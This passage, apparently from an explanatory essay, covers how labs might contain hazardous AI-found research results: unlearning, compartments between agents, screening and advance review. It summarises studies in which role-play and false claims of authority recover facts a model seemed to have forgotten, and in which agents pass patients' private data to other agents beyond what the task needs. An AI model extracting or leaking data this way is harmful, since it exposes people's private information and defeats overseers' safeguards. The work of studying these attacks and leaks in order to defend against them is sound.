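### Whether a model can forget

Deleting a run's files does not remove the finding from a model that was trained on it. Retraining a large model without the finding would work but would be very expensive. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

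So far, unlearning methods have mostly trained models to refuse hazardous requests without removing the underlying knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no existing method reliably makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%, but the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%.

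Persistent questioning can often recover facts that a model seems to have forgotten. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small model facts about 200 invented authors and applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. The model seemed to have forgotten them when asked ordinary questions. A second model then questioned it using tricks such as role-play and false claims of authority, and between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers revealed some of the facts, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning. An automated judge scored the answers, and people who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

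Anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. According to the paper, even compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can bring such knowledge back.

Preventing a model from learning the material in the first place works better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. In some of the models, they also interrupted training at intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an adversary would need to restore the model's medical knowledge.

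| Method, applied to the largest model | Medical text needed to restore the knowledge (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents before training | 100,000 |
| Removing them, then unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Removing them and suppressing medicine during training | 2,090,000 |

The twentyfold improvement grew with the size of the model. But an adversary could easily collect two million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words, or roughly 15 long books.

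These experiments try to remove whole subjects, which fill thousands of documents. A single finding is easier to keep out of training because the laboratory knows which run produced it and can exclude that run's logs. But excluding the logs does not remove the skill that led to the finding. A model that broke a cipher through general mathematical ability can probably break it again if asked, even if it was never trained on the logs of the first attempt.

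### Compartments between agents

AI agents often do research in teams, so the need-to-know rule has to apply between agents as well as between people. By default, agents tend to share more than they should. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents on 1,000 tasks that involved private data, only some of which each task required. The final output revealed unnecessary private data in 27.2% of runs, and messages between the agents did in 68.8%. In one case, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed many of the violations. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may leak less.

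The arrangement of a team of agents also affects how far private data spreads. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran the same tasks with different arrangements and found that private data reached agents added by the arrangement in 0% to 52.2% of cases, depending on the arrangement. The team with the 0% rate contained only the two agents that already had permission, so there were no added agents to receive the data. Each additional agent is another possible recipient, like another name on a compartment's access list.

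One remedy is to filter each message according to who will receive it. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter cut the leak rate for private data from 96.7% to about 29% while preserving 94.1% of permitted disclosures. A filter that removed private data regardless of recipient leaked about as much and preserved only 20.5%. Nearly all the remaining leaks were of private data the filter had failed to detect. That is worrying for hazardous findings, since a new idea about a cipher is much harder to detect than a name or an account number.

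Another approach, used in *SPA* (2026), is to apply the Bell-LaPadula rules to agents. Ordinary software labels each piece of information and blocks any transfer the rules forbid. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that this check has to happen outside the language model, because an attacker can mislead the model about what it is doing. An agent that would refuse to answer a direct question may reveal the answer when somebody asks it to fill in its part of a shared document.

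Labels that mark information as restricted can spread to harmless work. If an agent reads a restricted file at step 5 of a 20-step task, the software restricts that step and the 15 after it, because anything the agent does afterwards might draw on the file. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of such tasks without using real language models. Dividing the steps among more agents slowed the spread, and so did giving the sensitive steps to only a few of them. But the number of links to monitor can grow much faster than the number of agents. If every agent can message every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

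No arrangement fully prevented the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels. A person or trusted program must decide whether a summary still contains the secret, the same difficult decision compartment officials have always faced. The decision is easiest when the task requires little information. In an example from *MNC* (2026), an agent scheduling a meeting needs only a time when everyone is free, so the other agents can withhold each person's reasons for being unavailable.

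Dividing information can also make agents much worse at their work. Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models on 65 puzzles in which each agent held facts the others lacked (*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 2025). In one puzzle, a team had to choose an evacuation route, and the facts everyone knew favoured the wrong one. One agent knew the river was nearly level with the bridge, and another knew a dam upstream was about to release water. After discussion, teams answered 30.1% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

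People have the same weakness, though less severely. On three of the puzzles, human accuracy was 38.5% after group discussion and 60.4% when each person had all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%. The researchers chose puzzles that groups tend to get wrong when members don't share what they know, and simple discussion rules improved the agents' results considerably. But these agents could tell one another everything, which a real compartment would prevent.

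An AI laboratory may not need to divide the work into compartments. General Groves had to do so in the Manhattan Project because building a bomb took more than 100,000 people. An AI laboratory can often give the whole problem to one agent, or to a small team that shares all its information, and put the barrier around the entire run. This avoids most of the performance loss that dividing the work causes, but the whole finding escapes if the barrier fails.

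### The falling cost of repeating a search

Even perfect control of every copy of a finding can't stop someone else from asking another model the same question. Anthropic's July results suggest that a rival mainly needs a good enough model and the money to run it to reproduce the finding, and both are becoming easier to get.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to research, a search that cost $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The decline is usually fastest soon after AI first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. The same search would cost about $13,000 after one year at the faster rate and $213,000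 at the slower one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and level of performance.

Someone searching for an unknown weakness, unlike someone answering a test question, doesn't know in advance whether there is an answer. One reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that finished work also requires retries and people to check the output, so its price should fall more slowly. Suppose a search needs $100,000 of computing and $40,000 of experts' time to check the result. A 13-fold fall in computing costs would reduce the total from $140,000 to about $48,000. That is only a threefold saving, but it would still make the search affordable for many more people.

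A rival also needs access to a capable model. Open-weight models are the hardest source to control because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. Several groups have estimated how long these models take to match the best closed ones.

- For general abilities, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.
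- A Mozilla report, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- For cyber abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports these figures.
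- Epoch AI's estimate for cyber abilities is six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The estimates for cyber abilities are more relevant to a weakness in a cipher, but they compare open models with closed models already on sale, and unreleased models found the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses. If a comparable closed model reaches the public three months after the discovery, an open model might match it seven to ten months after the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to have replaced the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems by then, or nearly so, but most of the world will still be using it.

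This forecast could easily be wrong. A model can match another's average score and still fail at one exceptionally hard search. The largest open models also need expensive equipment. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower on a general index. These requirements would stop most hobbyists, but probably not an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group.

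### Safeguards that stop a model from repeating a finding

Developers of closed models can train them to refuse dangerous requests and can block the accounts of users who keep making them. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding such safeguards for cryptography. These safeguards will probably stop casual users and slow down skilled ones, who must get around them without attracting attention.

A model's refusals can reveal the secret they are meant to protect. If a model analysed RSA but refused to discuss one particular elliptic curve, anyone comparing the responses could infer where the weakness was. The developer has to block a much wider subject to hide the target, which means refusing some of the cryptographers who test replacement ciphers. Unlearning has a similar side effect. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that it can badly damage safe knowledge close to the hazardous subject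 while general test scores stay high.

Safeguards offer little protection for open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found them easy to bypass because nobody controls access and users can modify the model. A developer could try to make an open model worse at cryptography from the start, but the model would also lose much of its skill at mathematics and programming. Delaying the release of the strongest open models by a few months would be more effective, but every capable developer in every country would have to do it.

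### Thousands of results a day

Breit's reviewers read a manageable number of papers. Suppose instead that a laboratory's AI systems produce 10,000 findings a day and that one in 10,000 is hazardous. The laboratory uses an automated screen that catches 99% of hazardous findings and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 findings a day, of which one on average is hazardous, and a screen correctly classifies 99% of both hazardous and harmless findings. The screen nearly always catches the hazardous finding, but it also flags about 100 harmless ones each day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Over a year, it misses 1% of 365 hazardous findings, or between three and four.

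Experts would then have to examine the flagged results. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), doctoral students took an average of 1.47 hours to judge how harmful an AI-written answer to a hazardous scientific question was. At that speed, 101 alarms a day would need about 19 full-time experts. Each would read about 19 genuinely hazardous findings a year. At the earlier leak rate of 0.01 per person, there would be a 17% chance each year that at least one of the 19 experts leaked something.

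The answers in the SciHazard study were probably easier to judge than an original discovery, since much of the information was already public. Two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident in Anthropic's attack on AES. If every flagged result took a month to check and stayed restricted in the meantime, about 3,000 results would be waiting at any time, almost all of them harmless. Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar bottleneck across science, as generating ideas becomes almost effortless while testing them remains hard.

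Computers can check some results quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics that included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But this kind of check shows only that a proof is correct, and someone still has to work out what an attacker could do with it. A computer also can't confirm that a virus spreads more easily.

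### Whether AI reviewers solve the problem

AI systems could do much of the reading. How a second screen helps depends on how the laboratory combines it with the first. In this table, each screen catches 99% of hazardous findings and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Hazardous findings missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 100 | 3.7 |
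| Restrict a result only if both screens flag it | 1 | 7.3 |
| Restrict a result if either screen flags it | 199 | 0.04 |

The second screen adds little if both run on the same model, because it will tend to miss whatever the first missed. Models from different developers would probably be more independent, but a laboratory might then have to send its most dangerous results to a competitor.

AI reviewers are also less accurate than the 99% in this example suggests. The SciHazard study measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When experts gave each answer a single score for harm, their agreement with one another was only 0.57. It rose to 0.85 when they separately judged whether someone could carry out the instructions and how much the instructions added to public knowledge. An automated judge that also split up the question reached 0.77 agreement with the experts,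 compared with about 0.41 for the strongest earlier method. AI reviewers can therefore agree with experts nearly as well as experts agree with one another if they have precise questions to answer.

The automated judge decides whether a claim is new by searching the web for it, which is a serious drawback for secret findings. A laboratory that did this with a real hazardous finding would be describing the secret to a search company. The laboratory would need to use an offline copy of the relevant literature instead.

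With precautions, AI reviewers can greatly reduce the number of people who see hazardous results. Each reviewer is given the finding and may leave another set of logs, so a laboratory can run it in isolation, let it return only one of three verdicts ("release", "restrict" or "ask a person"), and delete everything else. The verdict reveals almost nothing about the finding, and the reviewer can't disclose the finding later.

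A screen that reads one result at a time could pass every piece of a dangerous method, because some hazards appear only when results are combined. In the MemCut experiment, models worked out 96–99% of the secrets from the clues together, but none from its single best clue. Catching such hazards requires a reviewer that sees many results together, and that reviewer's memory would become the most valuable thing in the laboratory to steal.

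### Reviewing a run before it starts

A hazardous result may already be in shared files and ordinary logs by the time screening flags it. A laboratory can avoid this by deciding which compartment a run belongs in before the run starts.

The reviewer first checks the topic for obvious hazards, such as a search for weaknesses in deployed ciphers or for changes that make a pathogen spread more easily. She then asks what the most dangerous plausible result would be, who could use it, and whether anyone could repair the weakness it exposed. If the answers are worrying, she can refuse the run or put it in a sealed environment with its own logs, no internet access and a short list of readers. She also names the person staff should call if the run succeeds and sets a point at which the agent must stop. The American government reportedly wanted something similar when it asked for a small, closely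 supervised team to do any further cryptography research.

Suppose this review selects 5% of the laboratory's runs and those runs produce 90% of its hazardous findings. Most hazardous findings would then appear inside a compartment from the start. The selected runs would produce 500 findings a day, of which about one in 560 would be hazardous, so experts could examine them more carefully. But the other runs would still produce about 36 hazardous findings a year where nobody expected them, so the laboratory would have to keep screening everything, and the number of false alarms would hardly change.

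Unexpected findings limit any system of advance review. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their 1940 result with fission, and a reviewer who read only their plans might have missed the connection too. AI agents make advance review harder because they choose many of their own steps. An agent with permission to speed up encryption software might discover that the encryption is weak. The laboratory can reduce the problem by monitoring runs and moving a run into a compartment as soon as its subject changes, but it will then also have to find the copies the agent has already made.

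Topic review also slows harmless work. Reviewing every run individually would take far too long, so a laboratory would have to approve whole categories at once. Broad categories delay many harmless projects, while narrow ones miss more unexpected findings. Strict review makes sense in the few fields where the damage from a result would take years to repair, but less so for software bugs, which do much less lasting damage if missed.

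### How much AI can speed up repairs

Faster discovery would matter less if AI also shortened remediation time. In the survival formula, rediscovery affects the result only through r × T, so a sixfold rise in the rate of rediscovery leaves the result unchanged if repairs also become six times faster. Supporters of rapid AI development can reasonably point out that the models that find flaws can also write and test fixes.

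Repair requires installing a fix as well as writing it. In the table, AI cuts the time to write and test a fix from 30 days to three but leaves installation time unchanged, while the rate of rediscovery rises from one to six a year. These figures are illustrative and ignore leaks.

| System | Installation time | Chance the secret lasts until the repair, before AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
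| Browser that updates itself | 5 days | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Web server with a busy owner | 60 days | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Device with a cipher in its hardware | 5 years | 0.006 | Under 0.001 |

Faster repairs almost cancel out faster discovery for the browser, but fall far short of doing so for the web server because most of the delay comes from the owner. Secrecy could not have protected the hardware device for long in either case.

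AI might also speed up installation. Companies often delay an update because it could break their other software, and AI could test for that. But somebody still has to approve the change, and many neglected servers have no active owner. Using AI for repairs can also spread the finding. If 20 companies each give the details to their own agents, those details will be in 20 more sets of logs before the fix is public.

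In biology, the slow steps are mostly physical. An AI system may design a promising drug quickly, but Tomašev and colleagues describe such a design as only the start of a testing process that can take a decade. Volunteers for clinical trials are often hard to recruit, and by one estimate, bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion in total. Governments can shorten trials in an emergency, but if an AI system designed a pathogen in an afternoon, testing a treatment would still take far longer.
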